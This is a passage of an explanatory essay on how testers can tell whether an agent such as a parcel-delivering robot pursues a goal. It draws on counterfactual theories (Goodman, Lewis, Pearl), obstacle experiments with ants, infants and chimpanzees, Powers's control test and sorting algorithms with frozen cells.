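| No flood, no trouble on L | 0.855 | Yes | 0.9 |

A robot that treats the failure as evidence crosses out the last row, because L works there, and rescales the probabilities of the other two. A robot that imagines the omnipotent being stopping the parcel in the last row keeps all three rows. For this robot, the chance of a flood is still 0.1, so R is as good as before.

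Both robots reason correctly. A robot that *learns* that L will fail should cross out the last row, but one that only *supposes* so may keep it. The two sentences about Kennedy's assassin differ in the same way. In Gietelink Oldenziel's original post, the tester gives the robot "a new piece of (counterfactual) information", which could mean either that the robot learns L will fail or that it supposes so.

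### Goodman's match

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem using the sentence "If that match had been struck, it would have lit." Striking a match doesn't guarantee a flame, so we rely on other facts, such as that the match was dry and there was oxygen in the room. But another fact is that the match did not light. If we hold that fixed instead of the dryness, we can argue just as well that if the match had been struck, it would have been wet.

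Nobody accepts the second argument, so there must be a rule about which facts to keep. Goodman said that the facts we keep must be *cotenable* with the supposition, meaning that they wouldn't have been false if the supposition had been true. This rules out keeping the fact that the match stayed unlit. But whether a fact is cotenable depends on what would have happened, so we can't evaluate one counterfactual without first evaluating another. Goodman did not find a way out of this circle.

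The robot is in the same position. It believes that there is probably no flood, and also that L seldom fails without one. Logic doesn't determine which belief it should keep when it imagines L failing. If it keeps the first, it concludes that something is wrong with L alone, and if it keeps the second, it concludes that there is a flood.

### Small miracles

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis replaced the question of which facts to keep with the question of which possible worlds are most like ours. On his account, "If *A* had happened, *C* would have happened" is true if some world with both *A* and *C* is more similar to the actual world than any world with *A* but without *C*. He then had to say which similarities count.

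Lewis uses the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. This second argument *backtracks*, meaning it reasons from a supposed change back to a difference in its past causes. Lewis grants that backtracking is legitimate in some conversations, but thinks we ordinarily keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

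To get this result from similarity, Lewis considers what would have happened if Richard Nixon had pressed the button for a nuclear attack. He assumes that the button works perfectly, that the laws of nature are deterministic, and that in reality Nixon doesn't press it. He compares four worlds in which Nixon does:

| World | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| *w*₁ | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles launch |
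| *w*₂ | Nixon presses the button without any breach of the laws of nature, so the whole past is different |
| *w*₃ | As in *w*₁, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets |
| *w*₄ | As in *w*₃, but every trace of what Nixon did vanishes too |

Lewis wants *w*₁ to be the closest world, since everyone agrees that there would have been a holocaust. He therefore gives first priority to avoiding large, widespread breaches of natural law ("miracles"), which excludes *w*₄. His second priority is to maximise the region in which the two worlds match perfectly, which excludes *w*₂. His third is to avoid even small miracles. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, which excludes *w*₃. The extra miracle in *w*₃ prevents the holocaust but leaves Nixon's fingerprints on the button, so it restores only an approximate match.

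Gietelink Oldenziel's omnipotent being does to the parcel what the second miracle in *w*₃ does to the signal, so by Lewis's ranking it is false that L would fail if the robot took it on a normal day. This doesn't count against the experiment, because the experiment stipulates the failure. We therefore need the closest world where the robot takes L *and* fails, and the same priorities favour one with a late miracle. A flood would require different weather for hours or days beforehand, whereas a miracle on the doorstep leaves history unchanged until the last moment.

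Interfering later also removes fewer of the action's other effects, an advantage unrelated to similarity. Suppose a robot takes L because it likes the view from the bridge. If the tester tells it that a barrier has closed the bridge, it loses the view and may go to R, which would make it look as if it cared about the parcel. If the being intervenes at the doorstep instead, the robot still gets its view, so it stays with L and fails the test.

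"The last possible moment" still leaves some details open. Lewis points out that if a match is a foot away from the box at noon, supposing that someone strikes it at noon requires allowing time for it to travel. He accepts a short transition period and expects that there is often no fact about exactly what would happen during it. Similarly, the being could freeze the robot at the door or make the parcel disappear, and the difference would matter to a robot that has to pay for lost parcels.

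Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reports James Woodward's objections that Lewis's ranking gives some wrong answers, is often too vague to give any, and doesn't explain why people would judge similarity this way. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases the ranking doesn't even keep the past fixed. His argument concerns irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. A tiny change to the fried egg, traced backwards by the laws of physics, leads to a past in which nobody cracked it. One small miracle is therefore enough to join that past to our future, though Lewis thought this would take a very large one.

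Other philosophers allow backtracking. Bennett's analysis in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (1984) allows conditionals about earlier and later times together. We can say that if Adlai Stevenson had been president in 1953, he would have won the 1952 election and the Vietnam war would not have escalated in the 1960s. This would allow a robot to suppose that L fails and conclude that there would have been a flood.

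Stern gives a practical argument for the ban, using the example of Pete Carroll, an American football coach whose team lost the 2015 Super Bowl after he called for a pass. To make better decisions in future, Carroll should ask what would have happened if he had called for a run in the same circumstances. It doesn't help him to know what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to make that call.

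This is a good reason for agents not to backtrack from their own choices. It is a weaker reason for the robot to ignore the flood, because the robot would be reasoning from a bridge's failure, which it didn't choose. Someone about to cross a river has good reason to wonder why a bridge is going to fail.

### Replacing one equation

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, replaces an equation instead of comparing worlds. Let *F* be 1 if there is a flood, *A* the robot's route and *G* whether the parcel arrives, with *G* = *g*(*A*, *F*, *U*). The clean counterfactual replaces this equation with

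*G* = 0 if *A* = L, and *G* = *g*(*A*, *F*, *U*) otherwise.

The equation for *F* stays the same, so the chance of a flood is 0.1 and the robot should choose R. Setting the goal to fail, do(*G* = 0), would be too strong, because every route would then fail and the robot would have no basis for choosing one.

This method is much more explicit than Lewis's, but it gives an answer only after someone has drawn the model and decided where to change it. We could also make L fail by setting *F* = 1, and then R would fail too. The method also needs the unchanged equations to be autonomous, and equations for people's decisions may not be autonomous, as Lucas showed in his critique.

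The being doesn't have to be physically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two notions of intervention. A *setting* intervention gives a variable a new value, whether or not anything could bring this about. A *possibility-constrained* intervention must be possible in some sense, which might only require a coherent theory of what would follow. For example, nobody can double the distance to the moon, but we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides. The last-moment miracle is a setting intervention on the parcel's arrival. We have no comparable theory of how the robot will respond to being asked to imagine such a miracle.

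Fixing a fact is also different from the fact being true. Stern discusses a result by the philosopher Rachel Briggs, who used Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two soldiers, X and Y, both fire. Either shot would have killed the prisoner, and neither soldier fires without a signal. Consider the claim "If X had fired, then if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would have died." When we fix X's shot by an intervention, it no longer depends on the signal. If we then remove the signal, X still fires and the prisoner dies, so the claim is true. Since X did in fact fire, ordinary logic lets us conclude that the prisoner would have died without the signal. That conclusion is false, because nobody would have fired without the signal.

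Guarantee tests depend on the difference between an outcome that will happen because of what the agent does and one that will happen whatever the agent does. If a robot is about to deliver a parcel, the parcel is going to arrive, but this gives the robot no reason to stop. The robot has that reason only if the parcel will arrive even if it stops.

### What about the announcement?

The robot has also heard the tester say that L will fail, and it may wonder why. The blog post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* explores this difficulty with the trial of a man called RM. A journalist who is giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with a gang. The judge tells the jurors to act as if he hadn't. Suppose a juror has also noticed that RM has the tattoo of a rival gang whose members all took part. The post distinguishes four ways to obey the judge:

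| Kind of counterfactual | What the juror does | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Sets the brawl to "false", cuts it off from its causes and keeps everything she has observed | The journalist's and judge's remarks need another explanation, such as a conspiracy against RM |
| Evidential | Treats the absence of a brawl as something she has learned | The tattoo needs another explanation as well, such as a mad tattooist |
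| Closest world | Imagines that nobody mentioned a brawl and RM has no tattoo | She judges RM on the rest of the evidence |
| Closest model | Imagines being a juror with no special knowledge of the case | She can do the same even if she saw the brawl herself |

The first two could lead the juror to acquit RM, since a guilty man would not need to be framed, but this is plainly not what the judge meant. The post concludes that the reason for asking someone to imagine something can matter more than what they are asked to imagine. The judge wants a fair trial, so the jurors should reason as if they had never heard about the brawl.

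The tester wants to find out whether the robot cares about the parcel, which is also a reason to interpret the announcement as giving no information about the river. But the robot can infer this only if it knows the tester's purpose, and a robot that knows it is being tested may behave differently as a result.

### Changing one thing at a time

Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention, which the experimenter with the tweezers had to meet, also apply to the tester's announcement. The announcement doesn't fully determine the robot's belief about whether L will work if the robot trusts its own judgement more than the tester's. It affects the robot's choice of route other than through that belief if the robot takes it as a hint to choose R. If the tester makes such announcements only in wet weather, when the robot is already wary of bridges, they also coincide with another influence on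 the choice.

The inference to a flood need not break any of these conditions. If the robot believes that L will fail, infers a flood and therefore avoids R, the path to its choice goes through its belief about L. An ideal intervention is supposed to let such consequences follow. The clean counterfactual requires the more specific notion of a direct effect, which Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, defines as the effect of *X* on *Y* when further interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed.

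The tester therefore needs a second intervention, such as showing the robot that the river is low. This raises the robot's estimate of the chance that R works from 0.81 to 0.9. Like the money that compensated the shopper, it offsets an unwanted effect of the first intervention. The robot now picks R if it wants to deliver the parcel, even if it reasons from evidence.

Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes several causes at once. A tester who shut L by opening a dam upstream would shut R too, and couldn't tell which closure had changed the robot's route. The remedy is to shut L alone, or to measure the effect of shutting R separately.

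Other interventions are ambiguous because the variable is too coarse. Dong takes an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) about total cholesterol. Its two main components are low-density lipoprotein, which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein, which protects against it. Suppose a trial uses diet to keep one group's total cholesterol high and another's at a medium level, and the second group gets 20% less heart disease. Even if patients were assigned at random, we couldn't infer the effect of medium cholesterol from this result, because patients can reach the same total with very different mixtures of the two.

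"L will fail" is ambiguous in the same way:

| Why L fails | Chance that R works | Chance that the detour works | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lorry has broken down on L | 0.81 | 0.6 | R |
| The being stops the parcel at the door | 0.81 | 0.6 | R |
| There is a flood | 0 | 0.6 | Detour |
| The robot has lost a wheel | 0 | 0 | None |

Dong emphasises that an intervention can be well defined for one effect and ill defined for another. For example, manipulating total cholesterol might have a clear effect on some other aspect of health. Here, it isn't well defined whether the robot should go to R, but a robot that wants to deliver the parcel should leave L as long as it can still move. A tester can therefore draw a more confident conclusion from whether the robot leaves L than from where it goes instead, but will learn less about its goal.

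At least one causality researcher suspects that this problem makes Pearl's framework unsuitable as a mathematical theory of agency. The framework's variables stand for abstractions, and it is unclear what it means to intervene on an abstraction. For example, "the robot delivers the parcel" covers countless different movements, as does any other description of an action or goal that a tester is likely to use.

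Appealing to possible worlds doesn't avoid the difficulty, because L also fails in many worlds and we have no principled way to weight them. But the doubt is too sweeping, since a coarse variable is harmless if every way of changing it has the same effect on whatever we are studying. Engineers can often check this for bridges, but it is much harder to check for a robot's beliefs, where the clean counterfactual requires changing one belief and no others.

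### Menus and moves that carry information

In one version of the Intentional Agency Experiment, the tester withdraws each corridor once the robot has chosen it. The robot doesn't have to believe anything strange, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1993 that a list of options can itself be informative. If someone you hardly know invites you to tea, you might prefer accepting to going home. If they offer you a choice of tea or cocaine, you might go home, because the offer has changed what you think of them.

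Economists usually require that if you choose an option from a long list, you also choose it from any shorter list that contains it. Sen's guest breaks this rule. He goes home when he is offered tea or cocaine, but stays when he is offered only tea. His tastes are the same in both cases, but he learns from the offer of cocaine that he would be having tea with a drug dealer. A tester who assumed that tea was the same option in both cases would think that the guest didn't know what he wanted.

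Removing an option can also give the robot information. If L disappears from its list, the robot may suspect that the city has closed L because of high water. The robot then has the same reason to avoid R as if the tester had told it that L would fail.

Game theorists have to decide what a player should believe when another player makes a move that the theory says they won't make. Suppose Ann can stop a game at once or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop it or trust her, and if he trusts her, she can take everything or share. The payoffs are as follows:

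| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann continues and Bob stops | 1 | 1 |
| Bob trusts Ann and she takes everything | 5 | 0 |
| Bob trusts Ann and she shares | 4 | 4 |

Ann would take everything at the end, so Bob would stop before then, and so Ann stops at once. This backward reasoning depends on what Bob would do if Ann continued, but it also implies that she never continues. That leaves open what Bob should think if she does.

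Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that players should treat such a move as a slip of the hand. He assumed that every player has a tiny chance of making a mistake at each turn, and that a mistake at one turn doesn't make another more likely. Bob should then expect Ann to take everything, so he should stop. Selten's "trembling hand" is like the extra neurons that fire in Nixon's brain, in that it explains the unexpected move without giving Bob any new information about Ann.

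Bob could also learn from the move. Suppose he thinks that one person in 20 is generous, and always continues and shares, while everyone else means to stop but slips one time in 50. When Ann continues, the probability that she is generous rises to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72,

so trusting her is worth about 0.72 × 4 = 2.9 to him, compared with 1 for stopping. He trusts her, although his preferences are the same as those of a Bob who stops. And if Ann expects him to reason like this, she has a motive to continue on purpose, so treating unexpected moves as slips is often a poor account of real opponents. Selten's assumption is useful for stating what a strategy recommends everywhere in a game. It isn't a general rule for interpreting behaviour.

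### The missed putt

When we suppose that an action fails, we can also make the mistake of keeping too much the same. In *Philosophical Papers*, Austin (1961) describes a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. He doesn't mean that he would have holed it if conditions had been different, or if he had tried, since he did try.

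If the world is deterministic, a golfer who misses a putt would miss it every time with exactly the same grass, wind, muscles and thoughts, so it seems that he lacked the ability to make it. If we let the conditions vary enough, he succeeds, but so does a beginner whose ball happens to roll off a stone into the hole, and everyone would then count as having the ability.

Austin would have denied that the golfer lacked the ability, because he thought people can try to do something they are able to do and still fail. He also thought further experiments might confirm that the golfer could have holed the putt he missed. Daniel Dennett later objected that such experiments don't recreate the exact conditions. A golfer who wants to show that he could have holed the putt takes ten more like it, with the ball in slightly different places, and we believe him if he holes nine.

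Dennett's reply explains what golfers ordinarily mean, though perhaps not everything Austin wanted to say. It also fits Austin's own terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, throughout his work Austin distinguishes between a general ability, an opportunity to use it and a particular use of it. The ten putts are evidence of a general ability, and the missed putt was both an opportunity to use it and a use that went wrong.

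The tests of intention already depend on which facts we hold fixed. R succeeds with probability 0.81 only if we let the river and the traffic vary. If we fix the exact conditions of a particular morning, R is either passable or not, so its chance of success is 1 or 0. If it is impassable, the detour may be the only route that would have worked, and by that standard a sensible robot that picked R chose the wrong action.

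To rank the robot's options, the tester has to keep some things fixed, such as where the bridges are and how often the river floods, and let others vary. In a causal model, the equations stay fixed and the *U* terms vary. The tester should vary whatever the robot couldn't have known when it chose, because the test is about its aims, not its luck. The golfer's friends would vary more than this to judge his skill, since they would also let his concentration change from one putt to the next.

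### Choosing what to fix

None of these proposals gives a rule that applies to every case. Pearl's method of replacing an equation is the most useful definition of the clean counterfactual, because the tester must state what changes and what doesn't. Lewis's account is more general, but it relies on judgements of similarity that are at least as uncertain as the counterfactuals they are supposed to explain. His ranking does give a reason to make the change as late as possible, though the example of the robot that likes the view gives a better one.

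It doesn't follow that a real robot must reason in this way to count as having the goal. If it hears and believes that L will fail, it should think about floods. The tester in the flood example made the mistake of calculating what the robot would do on one interpretation of the announcement and treating any other choice as evidence about its aims.

One solution is to accept any choice that makes sense on some reasonable interpretation. Both R and the detour would then pass, and only staying with L would fail. But allowing more interpretations makes the test less informative, because a robot that picked one of the three routes at random would pass two times in three, instead of one time in three if only R counts.

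It is often better to choose options for which the interpretations agree. Suppose the detour succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. A robot that changes only its estimate for L compares 0.81 with 0.2, and one that suspects a flood compares 0.28 with 0.2. Both take R if they want to deliver the parcel, so a robot that takes the detour has probably failed for a reason related to its goal.

A worse detour also makes the test less sensitive to suspicions the tester hasn't thought of. For example, the robot might wonder whether the omnipotent being who stops it on L would also stop it on R, but not on the detour. If the detour succeeds with probability 0.6, the robot avoids R once it thinks this is more than about 26% likely. If the detour succeeds with probability 0.2, that threshold rises to about 75%.

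## What does putting an obstacle in the way show?

The blocking test imagines an omnipotent being who stops a parcel at the door. Experimenters can't do that, so they use obstacles such as walls as a practical stand-in. Gietelink Oldenziel himself suggested that, to find out whether an ant is looking for sugar or just wandering, we can check whether it heads for the sugar, then block its route and see whether it tries to get round. He thought people might test for agency this way in everyday life. Psychologists were reasoning about obstacles more than a century before he wrote down P(*G* | *A*) = 0.

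### Romeo at the wall

Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet. If you cover the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card for ever, although they would reach the magnet if they moved round the edge. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) compared the filings with Romeo, who also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way. If someone builds a wall between them, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. James also compared a bubble with a frog, both of which rise towards the air from the bottom of a pail of water. If you put an upturned jar of water over them, the bubble lodges under the glass, while the frog swims back down and explores until it finds the rim.

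James concluded that the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet or not depending on accidents, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to it. He made this difference his criterion of mind, so that a creature has a mind if it pursues future ends and chooses means to reach them.

Some of the experiments James reported suggest that this criterion is too generous. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog often uses the left one instead. The nineteenth-century writers Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery couldn't do this, because the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel when the first is empty. James declined to say whether they were right. Elsewhere he compared the defensive movements of such frogs to those of a jumping-jack,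 because they hardly vary from one trial to the next.

An engineer could build a machine that moves its left arm whenever its right arm fails to remove an irritant. Getting round an obstacle therefore shows that a system has a suitable response to that kind of failure, but not whether an idea of the goal produced the response, which is what James wanted to know.

### Persistence and plasticity

Twentieth-century philosophers tried to describe goal-directed behaviour without mentioning ideas. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace two criteria through this work. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after something disturbs it. *Plasticity* is the tendency to find such a path from different starting points. A torpedo homing in on a ship is persistent if it veers towards a pod of noisy whales and then resumes its pursuit. It is plastic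 if it can find the ship starting from either the south or the west.

Gerd Sommerhoff required flexible behaviour of this kind in 1950, and Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the distinguishing mark in 1953. But a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push, and it gets there from any point on the rim. Ernest Nagel excluded the ball by arguing that a goal-directed system has several parts that respond to changes in one another so as to correct deviations, and the ball has no such parts. Requiring an internal mechanism creates a different problem if the mechanism must use signals from the goal. Nobody could then seek the Holy Grail, because something that doesn't exist can't send signals.

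Lee and McShea put off the search for a definition and measured the two properties instead. Suppose a creature makes *n* moves, of which *m* take it closer to the goal, and that a creature moving at random would get closer with a share *r* of its moves. Then

persistence = (*m*/*n* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

This measure is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is towards the goal. Plasticity is 1/*s*, where *s* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the length of the path to the goal plotted against the starting distance. The slope is 1 for a creature that always goes straight to the goal.

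They applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming along a channel towards a chemical that attracts them, and to a person who slid one finger over a metal plate to find a hidden heat source, in 40 runs. The ball in the last row of the table is an addition. It rolls to the bottom of a bowl of treacle, which is thick enough to stop it overshooting.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
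| Bacteria | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.50 or 0.71, depending on the finish line |
| Person | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances | 0.18 |
| Ball in treacle | 1 | 1 |

A persistence of 0.04 means that the bacteria moved up the channel about 52% of the time. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria with the person, because the two set-ups were so different. They also state that no score can establish that a system is goal-directed, and that whoever uses the measures must already know where the goal is. The ball's perfect score therefore doesn't count against their view, but it does show how little the scores have to do with James's test. Neither of their experiments included an obstacle, since they treat persistence as a bias towards the goal from any point, however the creature got there. Without the card in the way, James's filings would also score 1 on both measures,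 and we wouldn't see that they can't go round it.

*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) builds on McShea's theory and treats agents as a subset of goal-directed systems, so a high score for either property would not be enough for agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead starts from a causal model, treats some variables as a decision and a utility, and measures how accurately that assumption predicts what the system does. The philosopher Okasha points out that mid-20th-century biologists and philosophers debated the apparent goal-directedness of living things in general, whereas people who study animal minds separately debate which animals are capable of "goal-directed behaviour". A bacterium could easily count as goal-directed in the first debate but not in the second.

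### Ants in a maze

In *Optimisation in a natural system* (2011), Chris Reid, David Sumpter and Madeleine Beekman blocked the route of Argentine ants in a maze. The maze was based on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and had a nest at one end and food at the other. Two of its 32,768 possible routes were the shortest. The researchers gave each colony an hour to establish a path, then closed off sections of the maze and opened new ones. The ants first went around the blockage and later settled on a better route. Colonies that had been free to explore the maze before it contained food adapted more successfully, which the researchers attributed to the scent the explorers had left.

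This is good evidence that the traffic depends on where the paths lead, but weaker evidence about what any one ant wants. Argentine ants follow scent trails and reinforce them as they walk, so a colony can abandon one route for another even if no single ant compares the two. The researchers opened new sections at the same time as they closed old ones, which suited their study of a changing problem. Someone testing for intention would want to make these changes separately, since an ant might enter a new passage just because it is new.

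### What infants and chimpanzees make of obstacles

If Gietelink Oldenziel is right that people use obstacles to recognise agency, we might expect them to start doing so early in life. György Gergely, Zoltán Nádasdy, Gergely Csibra and Szilvia Bíró tested this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). They repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. They then used two new animations without the barrier. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

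Infants usually look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. A control group, which had first watched the same jump with the barrier off to one side, where it blocked nothing, looked at the two new animations for about the same time. Infants apparently expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal only if they had first seen it jump over a barrier that was in its way. In a 1999 follow-up, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues found the same pattern at nine months but not at six.

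An obstacle test needs an alternative for the agent to switch to, and infants also seem to pay attention to alternatives. In *Can a self-propelled box have a goal?* (2005), Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself to one of two objects. When the objects swapped places, the infants looked longer if the box went to the other object than if it went to the one it had approached before, so they seemed to think it had a preference. Other infants first saw the box approach the same object when no other object was there. When a second object was added, they looked about equally long whichever one the box approached.

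Luo and Baillargeon explained their result by arguing that approaching the only thing available is no evidence of preferring it, as with the ant that has one path. But Mikołaj Hernik and Victoria Southgate (2012) found that nine-month-olds did expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier target when a new option appeared, even though they had not seen it choose between the two. They discuss persistence as a source of evidence besides choice. The two findings are compatible if effort to reach a target can be evidence of preference even when there is no alternative, though the infants' ages and the displays also differed.

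Chimpanzees can apparently distinguish failing from not trying. Josep Call, Brian Hare, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested this in *"Unwilling" versus "unable"* (2004) by having a person offer chimpanzees food through a hole and then not deliver it. Sometimes the person was unwilling and, for example, teased the chimpanzee by pulling the food back, while at other times the person was willing but clumsy, or something was in the way. Although the chimpanzees got no food in either case, they did more to get it and left earlier when the person was unwilling. Nobody had trained them to respond differently.

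Kenny and Duff ask whether the agent would have failed if the effect had not come about, and answering them requires a similar distinction. An observer who sees an obstacle can explain why no food arrived without assuming unwillingness. The chimpanzees might have been responding only to the look of a teasing movement. Researchers make this less likely by using several kinds of unwilling and unable behaviour.

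These experiments show what observers infer when they see a detour or a failure, which supports Gietelink Oldenziel's claim about how we recognise agency. They don't show that obstacles reveal real goals, because an inference that comes naturally can still be wrong. The circles were drawings and Luo and Baillargeon's box was an object, so neither had goals or preferences, and the person with the food was acting a part in every condition.

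### Disturbing a thermostat

William Powers, who applied engineers' ideas about control to psychology, proposed a test that doesn't need an observer's intuitions. It looks for a *controlled variable*, something that a system keeps near a particular value. Powers set it out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
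2. Choose a disturbance that should change the variable, and predict how far it would drift if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable drifts as predicted, the guess was wrong.
4. If it drifts much less, find out what the system does to cancel the disturbance.
5. Check that the system can sense the variable, and that it loses control when it can't.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors. Running all the time, the heater would keep the room 25 degrees warmer than outdoors, so it has to run 60% of the time. We guess that the system controls the temperature of the room, and wait for the weather to disturb it. (All the figures are invented.)

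| Outdoor temperature | Predicted room temperature if the heater still runs 60% of the time | Actual room temperature | Share of time the heater runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 °C | 26 °C | 20 °C | 36% |
| −3 °C | 12 °C | 20 °C | 92% |
| −10 °C | 5 °C | 15 °C | 100% |

The thermostat passes in the first two rows. In the third it cancels only 10 of the 15 degrees, because the heater can't do any more. A tester who tried only extreme cold would underestimate how tightly the system controls the temperature.

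We can then refine the guess about what the system controls by putting a lamp beside the thermostat, which warms its sensor by 4 °C. If the system controlled the temperature of the room, the room would stay at 20 °C. Instead, the room cools to 16 °C, where the sensor reads 20 °C, so the controlled variable is the temperature at the sensor.

In a similar experiment, reported in *The ant odometer* (2006), Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf had desert ants walk 10 metres from their nest to food, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts and shortened others' before they walked home. Ants on stilts went about 15 metres before they started searching for the nest, and ants with shortened legs went less than 6. The ants were evidently tracking something like the number of steps, which normally brings them to the nest.

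Powers also turned his test into a game for two people. One player arranges coins on a table according to a secret rule, such as a zigzag. The other moves a coin and watches whether the first player corrects it. If she leaves a change alone, it did not disturb what she was controlling. The second player can work out the rule by trying different changes, without asking her.

A tester has to include all the passive forces in the prediction. A steady breeze will hold a marble slightly to one side of the bottom of a bowl. A tester who forgot about the slope would expect the marble to blow away, and might conclude that it was controlling its position. With the slope included, the marble moves exactly as far as predicted, so it fails the test for control. Similarly, a tester who didn't know that a house had thick walls might attribute the insulation's effect to the thermostat.

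Passing the test shows that the thermostat has something that senses a temperature and acts to keep it near a set value. A ball in a bowl can't do this, and the German philosopher Liebmann thought no machine could. In an argument that James quotes, Liebmann called it absurd to imagine a clock noticing that it was running slow and trying to correct itself. A thermostat does correct its errors, and nobody has to suppose that it has a mind.

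But the thermostat would fail James's test. If someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat goes on calling for heat, like the filings pressing against the card, and doesn't switch to another way of keeping the room warm, such as closing the curtains. Powers's test disturbs the outcome but leaves the system's usual means working, whereas an obstacle removes those means. A system can pass one test and fail the other, so a tester should try both.

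Whether to say that a thermostat has a goal is partly a matter of taste. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, advises readers never to hire a heating technician who doesn't think thermostats have "nano-goals". Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, and that algorithms can't. A householder chose the thermostat's setting of 20 °C, so the thermostat would fail Jaeger's requirement that a system set its own goals. Powers's test can't settle the disagreement, because a system cancels disturbances the same way wherever its set value came from.

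### Sorting numbers around broken ones

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) applied James's test to something even simpler than a thermostat. They studied short computer programs that put a row of numbers in order. Normally one program controls the whole row. In their version, each number is a "cell" that runs its own copy of the sorting rule. In bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.

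The obstacles were "frozen" cells. Some never started a swap but could still be moved by others, and some never moved at all. Zhang and colleagues counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one to its left. They also measured how much order a row gains after temporarily becoming less orderly, which they call delayed gratification. Since anything that moves at random will sometimes backtrack like this, they checked whether backtracking increased with the number of frozen cells. In bubble sort, their index rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. In insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. In selection sort they saw no clear trend.

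They take these results to show implicit goal-seeking in a system that has no hidden parts that could explain it. They acknowledge that the rules include no step for handling a frozen cell or checking whether a move had the desired effect. In *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms asked whether the algorithm aims for the sorted row or just follows its coded steps. Levin answered that it follows the steps and is "not an explicit goal-directed loop at all".

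The paper is about implicit goals, so that answer doesn't refute it. A better reason for doubt is that cells in bubble sort swap only with their neighbours, so nothing gets past an immovable cell, and the stretches on either side of it are sorted separately. We can calculate how many errors this would leave. If there are *k* numbers to the left of a frozen cell in a randomly ordered row, the largest of them is greater than the frozen one with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). In a row of 100 numbers with the frozen cell in a random place, this probability averages about 0.95. The same is true on the right, so we should expect about 1.90 errors. The table gives the expected errors for two and three frozen cells.

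| Immovable cells | Expected errors if nothing gets past them | Observed errors, bubble sort | Observed errors, selection sort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Bubble sort seems to do exactly what the filings do at the card. In selection sort, a cell can swap with a distant one, so numbers can jump over the obstacle. About one error per frozen cell remains, as we would expect if only the frozen cell were out of place. Yet selection sort is the algorithm in which backtracking did not clearly increase.

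Whether the algorithms backtrack depends on how we measure progress. If we count only adjacent pairs in the wrong order, the row 3, 4, 1, 2 has one error, because 4 comes just before 1. Bubble sort can swap those two to give 3, 1, 4, 2, which has two errors, so the row seems to have become less sorted. But if we count every pair in the wrong order, adjacent or not, the same swap reduces the count from four to three. Every swap in bubble sort or insertion sort reduces this count by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. By this measure neither algorithm ever takes a backward step, so neither delays gratification.

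Zhang and colleagues found that when some cells were frozen, rows whose cells each ran their own rule had fewer errors than rows under central control. This advantage could be useful for building systems from unreliable parts. But a procedure can be robust, still working fairly well when parts of it break, without looking for another way. When James's frog swims down, away from the air, anyone can see that it is taking a detour. In a space of possible rows, a tester can identify a detour only after deciding how to measure distance, and should choose a measure under which following the rules normally brings the system closer at every step.

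### When the ant climbs over

Gietelink Oldenziel anticipated that obstacles would give confusing results. If an ant overcomes an obstacle, he wrote, we should conclude that the obstacle did not make P(*G* | *A*) = 0, rather than that the ant chose a different action.

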